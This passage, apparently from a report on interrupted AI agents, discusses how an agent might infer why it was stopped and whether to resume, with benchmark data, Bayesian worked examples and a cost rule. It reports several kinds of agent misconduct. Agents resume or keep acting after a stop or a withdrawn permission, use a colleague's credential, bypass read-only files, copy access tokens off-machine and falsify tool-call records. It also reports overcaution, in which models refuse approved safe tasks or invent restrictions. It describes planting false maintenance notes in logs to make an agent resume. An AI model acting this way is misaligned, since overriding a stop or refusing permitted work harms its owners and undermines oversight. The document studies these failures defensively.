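People also disagree about some of this evidence. Two engineers who knew the correct answers independently judged whether the data supported them for 30 elements from Gopal and Krishnan's cases. They disagreed on six, four of which concerned a container whose process had ended, the fault type closest to an agent's interruption. One engineer thought a combination of memory activity, small file writes and open files was recognizable as a restart, and the other did not.

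### Plausible causes that nobody observed

Models tend to name a cause even when they have little evidence. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from five cloud services, including Microsoft Azure and GitHub. They removed sentences that revealed the cause, summarized the rest, and asked models what had gone wrong.

The researchers checked 375 answers by hand, from three models about 125 incidents. They found 99 answers (26.4%) correct, including seven that matched the real cause precisely. Among the 276 wrong answers, 84 contained invented facts and 73 contained errors of reasoning. The researchers could not classify another 103. In the remaining 16, the model declined to name a cause because it had too little evidence.

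In one incident, customers could not attach files to support requests. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The model's diagnosis was a problem with the "backend service, API, or database handling file uploads", a guess that would fit almost any failed upload. The diagnosis still scored well on automatic measures of similarity to the correct text, because it described the symptom in the right words.

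The three models were GPT-4.1 and two open models with about 32 billion parameters, and newer ones may be more careful. The low number of refusals is still striking, because a short summary of symptoms is often not enough to identify a cause. Tran and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect, and OpenRCA gives no credit for them either. Developers who tune a model to score well on such tests may teach it to guess. When EviRCA's code finds no clear anomaly, it passes on the largest deviations that fell short of its threshold, so the model always has something to choose from. An agent that must decide whether to continue someone's migration should instead decline to name a cause when the evidence is insufficient.

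A correct answer can also be a guess. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can succeed by matching patterns if a dataset labels only the root cause. They therefore also labelled the steps by which each fault spread, which they could reconstruct because they knew which faults had been introduced on purpose. According to *DataTrace* (2026), a study of diagnosis in data systems, the new labels showed that many correct answers lacked a sound chain of evidence. If an agent concludes that its process ran out of memory, its harness should require it to cite a supporting log entry or measurement, then check that the cited evidence exists.

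### False explanations in a log

A conventional monitoring program reads specific fields in a log, such as a time or an error code, and applies a rule to them. A forger has to change those fields to mislead it. A language model reads the whole entry as language, so a forger can also mislead it with a sentence elsewhere in the entry.

Suppose an operator kills the migration agent at 22:31. An intruder who wants the migration to continue writes in the log that the machine went down for routine maintenance and that all jobs should now resume. A program that counts errors would ignore this entry, but a model may accept it as a reason record because it is the kind of explanation the agent is looking for. Even if the model has been trained to ignore instructions in logs, the false explanation can do harm, because an agent that believes the interruption was routine maintenance may decide by itself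 that it is free to continue.

An intruder may not need access to the log file, because many programs log text that outsiders supply, such as a web address a visitor requested or a file name a user chose. The intruder could put a false explanation in that text, and the program would log it as usual. A tamper-evident log would not reveal this, because nobody altered the entry after it was written.

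When Riddell and colleagues withheld log alerts, the models became worse mainly at identifying the type of fault, by up to 13 percentage points. The models seem to rely on the wording of logs for this judgement. Someone who planted a false explanation in the logs would be trying to influence the same judgement, so it may be the most vulnerable. The study did not test planted text, so it does not show how often a model would be deceived.

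Extracting evidence with code offers some protection. If the model receives only times, numbers and names from a fixed list, text written by an outsider cannot reach it. EviRCA does not fully achieve this because one of its tools returns samples of raw log lines. Wang and colleagues evaluated its accuracy and cost, but not its resistance to attack. Hiding all free text would also hide genuine records of why an agent was interrupted, such as an operator's note that the migration must not continue.

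A better approach is to keep the text but treat it as a claim. The harness can label each entry with the program that wrote it and mark any part that came from outside. The agent can then check the claim against traces that whoever wrote the text could not easily have changed. If the machine had gone down for maintenance at 22:31, the three other agents on the host would have missed heartbeats then, but they did not.

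### When the model is the one that was interrupted

None of these studies tests whether an agent can tell why its own run was interrupted. The closest fault types are the ended processes in Market and MicroSS, but the label "process termination", like exit code 137, doesn't identify who or what ended the process. The possible answers don't include a deliberate stop, a pause or a handoff, so a model could score 100% on OpenRCA without having to recognize that a person had intervened.

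The tests also make the task easier. The model is told that a fault occurred and is given data from the right half hour. In OpenRCA, it is also told how many faults to find. It has measurements from the whole system, while a resuming agent may see only its own workspace. Riddell and colleagues also limited the number of common faults in the MicroSS data so that no single type would dominate, so the results do not show whether models properly account for base rates.

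In other respects, an agent may have an easier task. It usually has far fewer components to consider than the 56 in Market, and its saved conversation shows what it was trying to do. It can also run new checks, such as testing the read token again, while the models in these studies could only examine recorded data. However, the saved conversation is not always reliable, because agents have sometimes falsified records of their tool calls.

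Developers could measure this ability directly by interrupting an agent in each of the six ways, restarting it without a record of the reason, and asking it why it was interrupted. Some cases should leave identical traces, such as a kill signal from an operator and one from a supervising program. The correct answer in those cases is that the cause is unknown, and the test should give credit for that answer.

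## Combining the cues: a worked calculation

When the traces fit more than one cause, an agent can estimate how probable each cause is. It multiplies the base rate of each of the six causes by the probability of the cue under that cause, then divides each result by the sum of all six products. A few lines of code can do this, but finding the base rates is harder because the most detailed counts come from a different kind of program.

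### Counts from training runs

Companies that train large language models have published counts of what interrupts training. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions, 47 planned and 419 unexpected, in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing in AI. The itemized causes add up to 419, but one printed percentage is wrong. The 148 interruptions caused by faulty GPUs are 35.3% of the unexpected ones, not 30.1%, and correcting this raises the share of all GPU problems from 58.7% to 64%.

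The 47 planned interruptions include both automated maintenance, such as firmware upgrades, and changes that operators made to the configuration or the data, so people deliberately interrupted the run at most 47 times (10% of all interruptions). Another 32 interruptions were unplanned host maintenance, so maintenance accounts for between 7% and 17% of the total.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers far more jobs. Its counts add up to 55,365 incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months.

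| Incident | Count | Share | Closest of the six causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the software that runs programs on GPUs | 19,968 | 36.1% | Crash |
| Manual restart to change code or data | 9,582 | 17.3% | Pause |
| Processor overload | 6,095 | 11.0% | Crash or limit |
| Main memory ran out | 5,567 | 10.1% | Limit, if there was a memory cap |
| Job hung | 5,506 | 9.9% | Crash |
| Disk space ran out | 2,755 | 5.0% | Limit |
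| All others | 5,892 | 10.6% | Mostly crash |

Most of these categories are symptoms, which can have several causes. In one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, Wan and colleagues traced 21 of 26 hung jobs to the infrastructure and 5 to the users' code. Of 62 illegal memory accesses, 21 came from the infrastructure and 41 from the users' code.

Interruptions to training jobs are a poor guide to interruptions to agents, partly because training jobs are so large. A single faulty GPU can bring down the whole job, but 419 interruptions spread over 16,000 GPUs come to about one per GPU every six years. An agent on one server should rarely meet such a fault. It may instead lose its model provider, its token budget or its access to a database. People also interrupt agents and training jobs for different reasons. ByteDance's engineers mostly restarted jobs to make them faster or to test new settings,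 and the list has no category for jobs that somebody wanted to end for good. People have more reasons to stop an agent that changes their data.

The counts also include interruptions whose reason is already clear. *TrainMover* (2024), which describes a system for keeping training jobs running, distinguishes planned interruptions, such as scheduled maintenance with advance notice, from hardware failures that crash a job without warning. Suppose that 90% of Meta's planned interruptions had a recorded reason but only 10% of the unexpected ones did (both figures are invented). About 5 planned and 377 unexpected interruptions would then remain unexplained, so planned interruptions would make up about 1% of the unexplained cases, compared with 10% of all interruptions. An agent that has no recorded reason needs the base rates for unexplained interruptions, which may differ greatly from those for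 all interruptions.

### Counts from agent runs

Figures for agents are scarcer and depend heavily on the setting. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had OpenAI's Codex play 25 puzzle games, once with GPT-5.4 and once with GPT-5.5. He marked 10 of the GPT-5.4 runs and 7 of the GPT-5.5 runs as interrupted, for reasons such as a long service outage or an exhausted usage allowance. These counts exclude shorter failures, after which his software restarted the agent, up to ten times per game. By his account, the interruptions were all due to crashes or limits, and none was deliberate.

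Rodionov also points out that an agent that struggles with a game usually takes longer, which gives it more time to run into an outage or a limit. If 1% of runs fail in each hour, a five-hour run has about a 5% chance of interruption and a 48-hour run about 38%. Interrupted agents are therefore more likely than others to have been struggling already, even when the struggle did not cause the interruption.

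Being stuck may affect an agent's chance of reaching a limit more than anything else does. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that 1.5% of runs reached a set limit when the environment worked normally or had a fault the agent could repair, compared with 11.3% when something prevented the agent from verifying its work. An agent that had been repeating a failed test before the gap should use a higher base rate for limits than one that had been making progress.

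People interrupt an agent much more often when they are watching it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one request and the agent's work on it. Some of these interruptions were stops. In the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, the user's interruption often ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful.

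By comparison, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a test of small open models in coding work, recorded a technical error in 157 of 2,816 turns, or 5.6%. If both rates applied to one agent and every error ended its run, people would cause about 45% of its interruptions, whereas they caused none in Rodionov's account. The migration agent works overnight, probably with nobody watching, so it is more like Rodionov's agents. The best base rates would come from its own harness, if the developers counted interruptions and later found out their causes.

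### The database migration in numbers

Suppose the migration agent has established that its write token should have lasted another four weeks, so expiry does not explain the refusal. All figures below are illustrative, including the base rates, in which crashes are common and people intervene in 18% of interruptions.

An unexpired token should rarely fail after a crash or a limit, so the table gives both a probability of 0.02. Maintenance gets 0.05 because an administrator might replace credentials while doing it. Someone who stops an agent has more reason to withdraw its write access than someone who pauses it, who can often leave the token alone. A handoff may also require revoking the token so that only the new agent or person can write.

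| Cause | Base rate | Probability of the refusal | Product | Probability after the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.011 | 0.10 |
| Limit | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Maintenance | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| Pause | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.28 |
| Stop | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.37 |
| Handoff | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.018 | 0.17 |

The products add up to 0.108, and dividing each by this sum gives the last column. The probability that somebody interrupted the agent deliberately rises from 18% to about 81%. A stop is now the most probable single cause, but an agent that reported a stop would be wrong in 63% of such cases.

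Further cues may do little to separate the deliberate causes. The three other agents on the host never missed a heartbeat, which makes maintenance unlikely. Suppose this observation has a probability of 0.1 under maintenance, 0.8 under a crash and 0.9 under the other four causes. The probability of maintenance then falls to less than 1%, but the probability of a stop rises only to 39% and that of a pause to 30%. The odds of a stop against a pause remain 4 to 3, because the other agents would have kept running in either case.

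A cue whose probability differs between a stop, a pause and a handoff would be much more useful. For example, the database might show that another agent has continued the migration since 22:40. If the probability of this were 0.9 under a handoff and 0.02 under every other cause, the probability of a handoff would rise from 17% to about 90%.

### How far the base rates decide the answer

The next table repeats the calculation for the refused token with different base rates. The second and third rows change how often people intervene but keep the proportions within each group of causes. The last row swaps the base rates of a pause and a stop.

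| Assumption | Deliberate act, before | Deliberate act, after | Stop, after | Crash, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 18% | 81% | 37% | 10% |
| People rarely intervene | 1.8% | 27% | 12% | 40% |
| People often intervene | 60% | 97% | 44% | 2% |
| Stops twice as common as pauses | 18% | 85% | 60% | 8% |

The refusal is about 20 times more probable under the three deliberate causes, taken together, than under the other three. If fewer than about one interruption in 21 were deliberate, the other causes would remain more likely even after the refusal. The published figures for agents vary too widely for an agent to assume that the share of deliberate interruptions is above that threshold.

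As long as pauses are twice as common as stops, the probability that the interruption was a stop cannot exceed 45%, however often people intervene. To raise that probability above one half, the agent would need to know its particular operator's habits, and a count of crashes would not help.

How often each cause produces the cue matters as much as the base rates, because a crash can also lead to a refused token. If 10% of crashes led to one instead of 2%, the probability of a deliberate act would be 58%, and a crash would be the most likely single cause at 36%.

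### When two cues count as one

The configuration file that changed at 22:20 looks like a second piece of evidence. Suppose such a change has a probability of 0.60 after a deliberate interruption and 0.06 after any other, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. Multiplying the earlier odds by 10 would raise the probability of a deliberate interruption from 81% to 98%.

That multiplication is valid only if the two cues are independent once the cause is known. The general rule is

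P(A and B | cause) = P(A | cause) × P(B | A and cause)

where A is the refused token and B is the changed file. The last term is the probability of the changed file given that the token has also failed. Suppose a rotation script replaces the token every month and writes the new token's name into the configuration file. If this script is responsible for half of the refusals that follow a crash, a limit or maintenance, the file will have changed in at least half of those cases too. With the figures above, its probability becomes 0.53 instead of 0.06. The likelihood ratio of the second cue is then only about 1.1, and the probability of a deliberate act rises to 83%, not 98%.

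A single decision can leave many cues. METR (2026) describes how an attacker stole an API key from a machine on which a researcher was running agents. Staff then revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped and copied the machine, and replaced all the credentials on it. An agent restarted from that copy would find a long gap, refused tokens and records of the machine being stopped. These would look like three separate signs that somebody objected to its work, although they all came from one response to a theft.

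Sometimes an interruption causes cues to appear together. ByteDance's system holds back non-urgent code changes until the next failure and applies them during the recovery, to avoid a separate restart. Wan and colleagues describe this as a way to save time, but it also means changed code often appears just after a failure. An agent that found such a change could easily mistake the change for the reason it was offline.

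Designers may create overlapping cues on purpose. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes how several health checks at Meta's research clusters can react to the same fault, so that one may catch what another misses. Overlap makes detection more reliable, but three alarms from one broken connection are evidence of only one fault. An agent can look for a shared origin by checking whether two changes carry the same account name or happened within seconds of each other. In the migration, it could read the rotation script's log.

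### The ceiling that spoofing sets

If someone forges a cue for a cause with probability s whenever that cause is absent, the cue appears in at least a fraction s of those cases. The probability of the cue when the cause is present is at most 1, so the cue's likelihood ratio is at most 1/s.

Take a cue that appears in 90% of cases when the cause is true and in 1% when it is false, which is a ratio of 90. With a forgery rate of 5%, its probability when the cause is false becomes

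0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

and the ratio drops to about 15. A technically better cue hardly helps. If the cue appeared in 99% of true cases and only 0.01% of honest false ones, its ratio would be 9,900 without forgery but still just under 20 with it. Lowering s is the only way to raise the ceiling, for example by keeping a copy of the record where a forger cannot reach it.

When one person controls several cues, the chance that they forged all of them limits how much the cues can show together. Two independent cues with a ratio of 90 each would have a combined ratio of 8,100. If one intruder forges both together in 5% of false cases, the combined ratio falls to about 16, barely more than one cue would give with the same risk of forgery. Someone who controls the workspace could alter the log, the configuration file and its modification time in one session, so agreement among them does little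 to rule out forgery by that person.

Removing evidence has a similar effect. If somebody deletes a cue with probability d whenever its cause is true, the cue's absence can lower the odds of that cause by a factor of at most 1/d.

If an attacker damaged the migration agent's saved token in 5% of interruptions caused by a crash, a limit or maintenance, the probability, given the refusal, that the interruption was deliberate would be about 59% instead of 81%. The value of s is a guess. It depends on whether anyone has a motive and the necessary access, so it should be tiny for a routine job on a private machine and larger for an agent that handles payments.

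### Common errors weaken a cue too

Frequent false alarms put the same limit on how much a cue can show, even when no one forges it. In the theft at METR, which began in March 2026, the attacker asked an agent for its API key and used the key for three weeks, spending credits worth about $600,000. Such heavy use might have shown up as rate-limit errors, which a provider returns when an account sends too many requests. But METR's staff often run large evaluations on unreleased models and were used to seeing strange rate-limit and API errors, many of which did not reflect high usage.

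In an invented example, errors that appeared on 90% of days with abuse and 1% of normal days would have a likelihood ratio of 90 in favor of abuse. If they appeared on 60% of normal days instead, the ratio would be 1.5. In that case, the staff's habit of ignoring the errors was understandable, but it meant they needed other evidence. Two other possible warnings were missing. The usage dashboard did not show rate-limited requests to all users, and the model developer had given METR the credits for free, so no rising bill drew attention to the theft. METR has since worked to eliminate noisy alerts and added spending alerts where it could.

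Engineers can measure and reduce such noise. Kokolis and colleagues' health checks are tuned to fail in fewer than 1% of jobs that complete successfully. If a check failed in half of the jobs ended by a hardware fault, a failed check would favor a fault over a healthy run by at least 50 to 1. An agent could similarly count how often a given error appears in its own log on days when nothing went wrong. An API error at 22:30 is weak evidence if the log contains forty similar errors from the previous afternoon.

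### Casey's certainty scale

These calculations need an estimate of how trustworthy each record is. Casey (2002), in *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence*, doubted that investigators could usually calculate this for evidence from computer networks, because they cannot predict tampering or data loss and do not know how separate uncertainties combine. He calculated a margin of error for the clocks of 355 university computers, leaving out five that were more than a year slow, and called the result highly suspect.

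He instead proposed a scale that ranks evidence mainly by how well it resists tampering and whether independent sources agree. The examples below apply it to the migration.

| Level | Casey's label | Condition | Example in the migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Erroneous | Contradicts known facts | A note that the host was off at 22:31, when other agents on it were sending heartbeats |
| C1 | Highly uncertain | Highly questionable, for example because of missing entries or signs of tampering | A log with 18 missing entries |
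| C2 | Somewhat uncertain | One source without protection against tampering | The configuration file's modification time |
| C3 | Possible | Harder to tamper with, but too little evidence or unexplained inconsistencies | An unsigned heartbeat record on the monitor's machine |
| C4 | Probable | Protected against tampering, or several independent but unprotected sources agree | A chained log with valid checksums |
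| C5 | Almost certain | Several independent, protected sources agree, with small uncertainties | A chained log and signed heartbeats that both end at 22:31 |
| C6 | Certain | Tamper-proof and unquestionable | None; Casey knew of no such source |

A record can move down the scale as well as up. A cryptographically signed log entry starts at C4 but falls to C1 if there are signs that somebody has compromised the signed logs.

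Casey applies the levels to data, not to the conclusions people draw from them. In a harassment case, a login record at level C3 suggested that the main suspect had been connected to a computer for more than five days, including the time of the offence, but the system had never recorded his logout. Another log showed that no programs had been running under his account at that time, and it implicated somebody else. An agent that finds its old run still listed as RUNNING could make the same mistake, even if nobody has forged the record.

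An agent needs both the scale and the likelihood ratio. The record's level on the scale helps the agent choose a value for s, which should be higher for a C2 record than for a C4 one. The ratio then shows how far the record favors one cause over another. In *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing* (Casey, 2025), a summer school lecture, Casey himself presents the field in terms of competing hypotheses. In his account, forensic computing indicates how the evidence measures up under different possible causes of an event, but does not determine the cause.

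### The five cues compared

The table compares the five kinds of cue when an agent has no record of why it was interrupted. Tampering experiments suggest that forging consistent records of a whole event is much harder than changing one value, so a cue is harder to spoof when the agent can check it against more records.

| Cue | Best use | Reliability | Ease of spoofing | Conclusion it does not support |
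|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing heartbeats | Dating the end of the run and comparing it with other processes | Good for timing if the network is reliable, poor for the cause | Easy to block; signed heartbeats are hard to fake | That somebody meant to interrupt the agent |
| Elapsed time | Finding out whether the process froze or restarted, and matching the gap with a known timeout | Good when independent clocks agree, weaker on virtual machines | Easy on the agent's own machine, hard across several outside services | How long anyone meant the interruption to last |
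| Refused or changed credentials | Detecting a change in access | Good if the credential had not expired, almost no help with the cause if it had | Hard to forge over a verified connection, easy to cause by damaging a saved token | That the task should end, or that a working credential permits it to continue |
| Changed files | Finding out what changed while the agent was offline | Good for content if an earlier hash exists, poor for who made the change | Easy for a date or an author's name, harder when copies exist elsewhere | That the change caused the interruption |
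| Log gaps and exit codes | Finding out how the process ended and which entries are missing | Fair, and better with numbered entries and a remote copy | Easy in a local file, hard in a chained log with outside copies | Who or what ended the process, and why |

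## Whether to resume, wait or ask

Even if the migration agent knew that a bug in its harness ended the run at 22:31, it would not know whether it may continue. A crash does not cancel a task, but the owner could have cancelled the migration at midnight, given it to a colleague or restored the old database.

A restart is not a new instruction to continue the migration, because the agent can be restarted without anyone deciding whether to continue it. A technician who reboots the host starts every program on it, and a job scheduled for 04:14 starts whatever has failed.

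An agent that knows somebody interrupted it on purpose still can't tell from that whether to resume, because it doesn't know who did it or with what authority. A colleague of its owner with no say over the task may have killed the process because it was slowing down their own work. An administrator may have the right to stop any program on the host but not to cancel the task. The agent usually can't distinguish these interruptions from its owner's, so if it resumed on the grounds that such people can't cancel its task, it would sometimes override its owner.

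Usage limits are harder to classify, because a budget can be the owner's decision as well as a technical constraint. If the provider resets a quota at midnight, the agent has tokens again, but the owner may have meant the first allowance to be the most they would spend.

Whether an agent has permission to resume a task depends on who assigned it, what the assignment covers, and whether anyone with authority has changed the assignment since. The cause of an interruption is evidence only about whether someone has changed the assignment. There are three main views on what an agent should do when it cannot find this out.

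### Resuming by default

Many recovery systems, including Cloudflare's and OpenClaw's, restart an interrupted agent automatically. The argument is that most interruptions are faults and that waiting wastes computing time. In Meta's 54-day training run, 419 of 466 interruptions were unexpected. If engineers had taken half an hour to approve a restart after each one, about 16,000 GPUs would have stood idle for a total of nearly nine days.

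Long experiments run by agents have the same problem. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents have up to 24 hours to improve on the baseline methods in five published AI papers. The software includes a utility for resuming runs. If a run stopped in the evening and had to wait until morning for a person, the wait could last half as long as the experiment.

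Waiting can also do damage. A half-finished migration may leave an application reading some records from the old database and some from the new one, and the problem gets worse the longer the agent waits. An owner who had already given the agent permission to finish the migration overnight might reasonably be angry to find in the morning that it had stopped to wait for approval.

Resuming is easiest to defend when the agent can do little harm. ResearchGym's agents work in isolated containers, under optional limits on time and spending, so an unwanted continuation would mostly waste some computing time. The migration agent changes data that other people use, so an unwanted continuation could harm them. Most interruptions are faults, which makes resuming less likely to be a mistake but doesn't reduce the harm if it is one.

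### Holding and asking

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that agents should pause whenever the next action is not yet justified. They call this informed abstention. The agent blocks one action, identifies what is missing and takes a specific step to obtain it, without abandoning the task. They distinguish three gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | What the agent should do | Example in the migration |
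|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Information that the action requires | Ask for that information | The agent doesn't know which of two target databases to use |
| Verification | Confirmation of the current state | Run one limited check, then continue or hand over | The agent doesn't know whether its last write took effect |
| Authority | Approval for a high-impact step | State the exact step and its effects, and ask for approval | The agent doesn't know whether it may resume writing |

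If neither a question nor a check resolves the problem, the agent hands the decision to a person and explains what it tried and what remains unclear. Checking needs a limit because an agent could otherwise keep gathering evidence indefinitely, or change something while testing it.

The best argument for asking is that the owner can say in one sentence whether the interruption was a pause or a stop. No amount of evidence in the workspace can settle this, and the refused token leaves both about equally plausible.

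Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested the idea in 144 simulated scenarios involving personnel records and computer infrastructure. The agent should have paused in the 120 hazardous scenarios, while in the 24 safe ones the user had supplied whatever was missing. They compared agents with no special policy, agents with an instruction in the prompt, and agents with a checkpoint in the surrounding software that examined each tool call first. (This kind of checkpoint is unrelated to saved state.) In each cell below, the first figure is the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent paused, and the second is the share of safe ones that it completed.

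| Model | No policy | Instruction in the prompt | Software checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

When given only an instruction, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 refused nearly all the safe tasks, even though the user had explicitly approved them. They did much better on both measures with the checkpoint. But there were only 24 safe scenarios, so each one changes the safe-task figure by about four percentage points.

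The checkpoint would also need a change before it could help a resuming agent. It judged authority by using a separate model to look for the user's approval anywhere in the conversation. The migration agent's saved conversation may well contain a clear approval from the previous afternoon. The checkpoint would presumably accept that approval without checking whether it still holds after the interruption.

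### Leaving the reason to the runtime

A third view is that an agent should not have to infer the reason. The runtime, meaning the harness and the infrastructure beneath it, should record the reason where the agent cannot alter it. Whoever stops an agent knows whether they mean to pause it, end the task or hand the task over, and can record this in seconds. The agent may spend an hour reading logs and still get it wrong, or believe a false explanation that somebody planted there. Its judgment may also be biased. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that training and benchmarks reward agents for proceeding, which could lead an agent to favor whichever explanation lets it finish.

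Under this approach, the harness reads the record before it calls the model. After a stop, it doesn't restart the agent, so the agent has nothing to infer. Google Cloud's Scion already has separate commands for suspending and stopping an agent, and Android keeps exit records for phone apps.

The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. In a case study of OpenClaw, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommended running kill switches on a separate control system that the agent cannot tamper with. Such a system is a natural place to record why an agent was stopped, because its software handles every stop and can write the record.

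A missing record could mean either that a fault stopped the process or that an operator killed it by hand in an emergency. Developers can avoid having to determine which by making permission expire. Suppose the owner authorizes the migration until 02:00. When the machine restarts at 04:14, the harness finds no valid authorization and requests a new one, whatever caused the interruption. The drawback is that the agent will sometimes have to wait for a person after a harmless crash.

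Where developers can build such a system, it is more reliable than better inference by the agent about why it was interrupted. But many agents run without one and still have to decide whether to resume, wait or ask.

### The cost rule

An agent can make this decision without knowing the cause, if it has a rough idea of the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that somebody interrupted it deliberately and does not want it to continue yet. C is the cost of continuing when it should have waited, and W is the cost of waiting when it could have continued. Continuing has an expected cost of p × C, and waiting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W. The agent should wait if

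p × C > (1 − p) × W

which is the same as

p > W / (W + C)

If wrongly continuing is 20 times as bad as wrongly waiting, the agent should wait whenever the chance that continuing is wrong exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. It should therefore wait even if it is 90% sure that its process merely crashed.

In the worked calculation for the migration, the refused token made a deliberate interruption about 81% probable. The other base rates tried there gave probabilities from 27% to 97%. All of these are far above 5%, so the agent should not resume writing under any of them, even though the evidence is too weak to identify the cause.

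The threshold depends on the next step, however, and not on the task as a whole. The cost ratios in this table are invented.

| Next step | Cost of wrongly continuing, relative to wrongly waiting | Wait if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Count the rows in each table | One tenth | 91% |
| Copy rows into a scratch database | Equal | 50% |
| Write rows to the live database | 20 times | 4.8% |
| Delete the old tables | 1,000 times | 0.1% |

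At 81%, the agent may count rows but should do nothing else on the list. If an agent sees no suspicious cues and its operator intervenes in only 2% of interruptions, it may resume writing but should still ask before deleting the old tables.

Even read-only steps can do harm. If the owner stopped the agent because it was exposing customers' data, each further query could add to the harm. The agent can reverse a step only if it has saved the earlier state and will still have the access needed to restore that state. It cannot take back an email it has sent, or a row that another program has since read and acted on.

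Suppose the agent can also ask the owner, and that asking does a tenth as much harm as wrongly waiting and always brings a prompt, correct answer. With the 20-to-1 ratio, asking is then better than continuing once p exceeds 0.5%, and better than silent waiting until p reaches 90%. In practice the owner may be asleep, so an agent that asks at 04:14 may also have to wait, and the harm from each mistake can change in the meantime. If leaving the migration half finished becomes five times as harmful by morning, the ratio falls to 4-to-1 and the threshold for waiting rather than continuing rises to 20%.

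An agent biased toward finishing could choose figures that let it continue, so the owner should set the ratios in advance for each tool. Even with sound figures, when p is 4%, an agent that follows the rule will continue against somebody's intention in about 40 of every 1,000 interruptions. The rule is therefore suitable only when nobody has told the agent what to do. If the owner has ordered it to stop, low expected harm from continuing is no reason to disregard the order.

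### Carrying on after a change or refusal

Studies suggest that many agents continue when they should not, even when they can see the reason to stop. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted six models during 165 web tasks with messages that added to, corrected or withdrew part of the request. In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user supplied a different starting point. The agent left the old starting point in the route planner and reported times for the wrong journey.

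When the researchers spread the missing information over three messages, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 42% of the tasks, and the weakest, Mistral-Large-3, completed 14%. In the comparison runs, the models received only the initial request, so these figures could reflect trouble with updates, the difficulty of the tasks, or both. The interruptions were explicit messages that left the agent's memory intact, so an agent that resumes without an explanation has less information than these models had.

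In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether agents know when not to act. They generated 263 pairs of tasks that differed in one detail, so that the agent should act in one version and refuse or ask in the other. An agent scored only if it got both right, so one that always acted or always refused would score zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%, with Claude Opus 4.7 just behind. On average, the models were right in 81% of the cases where they should have acted and 59% of those where they should have refused or asked.

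In the tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already shown the agent that reason, so the agents usually had the evidence but didn't respond to it correctly. Conflicting evidence, which the migration agent faces, was the hardest of the eight categories, with an average score of 28%.

The models were also hardly more careful when the stakes were higher. They refused or asked in 63% of the tasks that would have changed something and 62% of those that only called for information. An agent that took the stakes into account would refuse or ask noticeably more often in the first kind. Some models acted before checking, and seven cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

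An agent can also carry on working after somebody's permissions have changed. In *CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), agents served one user in several groups that shared files and tools. In 96 of the 208 scenarios, the researchers first changed the situation, for example by removing a member or reducing someone's role, and the agent received notice of the change. They tested 13 combinations of model and harness and classified 795 security failures in these scenarios. In 29.9% of the failures, the agent continued an earlier job or relied on old memory as though nothing had changed. In another 19.4%, it kept honoring a withdrawn permission.

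Every scenario also included an attempt to trick the agent, so these failures were not due to the change alone. Several combinations disclosed protected information less often after a change than in unchanged groups. The classification is more useful as a list of ways an agent can fail than as an estimate of how often an honest user would see those failures. Chen and colleagues tested a reminder to respect the groups' boundaries in two harnesses running the same model. Disclosures fell from 83% to 59% of trials in OpenClaw but stayed at 96% in Hermes, so a written reminder is an unreliable substitute for a check in software.

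*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested a case much like the migration agent's refused token. The researchers cut real coding sessions off partway through and had another model play the user and the tools from there. In one scenario, a service rejected the agent's credential while a colleague's valid one lay in a nearby file. The three models tested used the colleague's credential in roughly 1% to 6% of audits. In another scenario, the agent had to edit a read-only file. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited bypassing read-only protection, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped doing so, but Kimi K3 sometimes still did.

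Even a rate of a few percent per session would produce many cases across thousands of agents. Developers have seen similar behavior in their own use. Lim and Neo cite an OpenAI report of GPT-5.6 Sol copying access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, although the user had only asked it to keep the job alive. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that when a model found a resource missing, it searched for it beyond the limits of its task.

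### Waiting for a condition nobody set

Agents also make the opposite mistake. In *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026), six systems acted as personal assistants through 60 simulated days of insurance, housing, work and family matters. They had to find problems in the records and deal with them before a deadline, and they succeeded in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the system.

The researchers classified the main problem in each of 1,936 failures. In 18.9%, the agent imposed a restriction on itself that the task did not contain. That share ranged from 2.4% for OpenAI's Astra to 29.8% for Qwen. In another 21.3% of the failures, the agent chose a poor action or failed to follow up.

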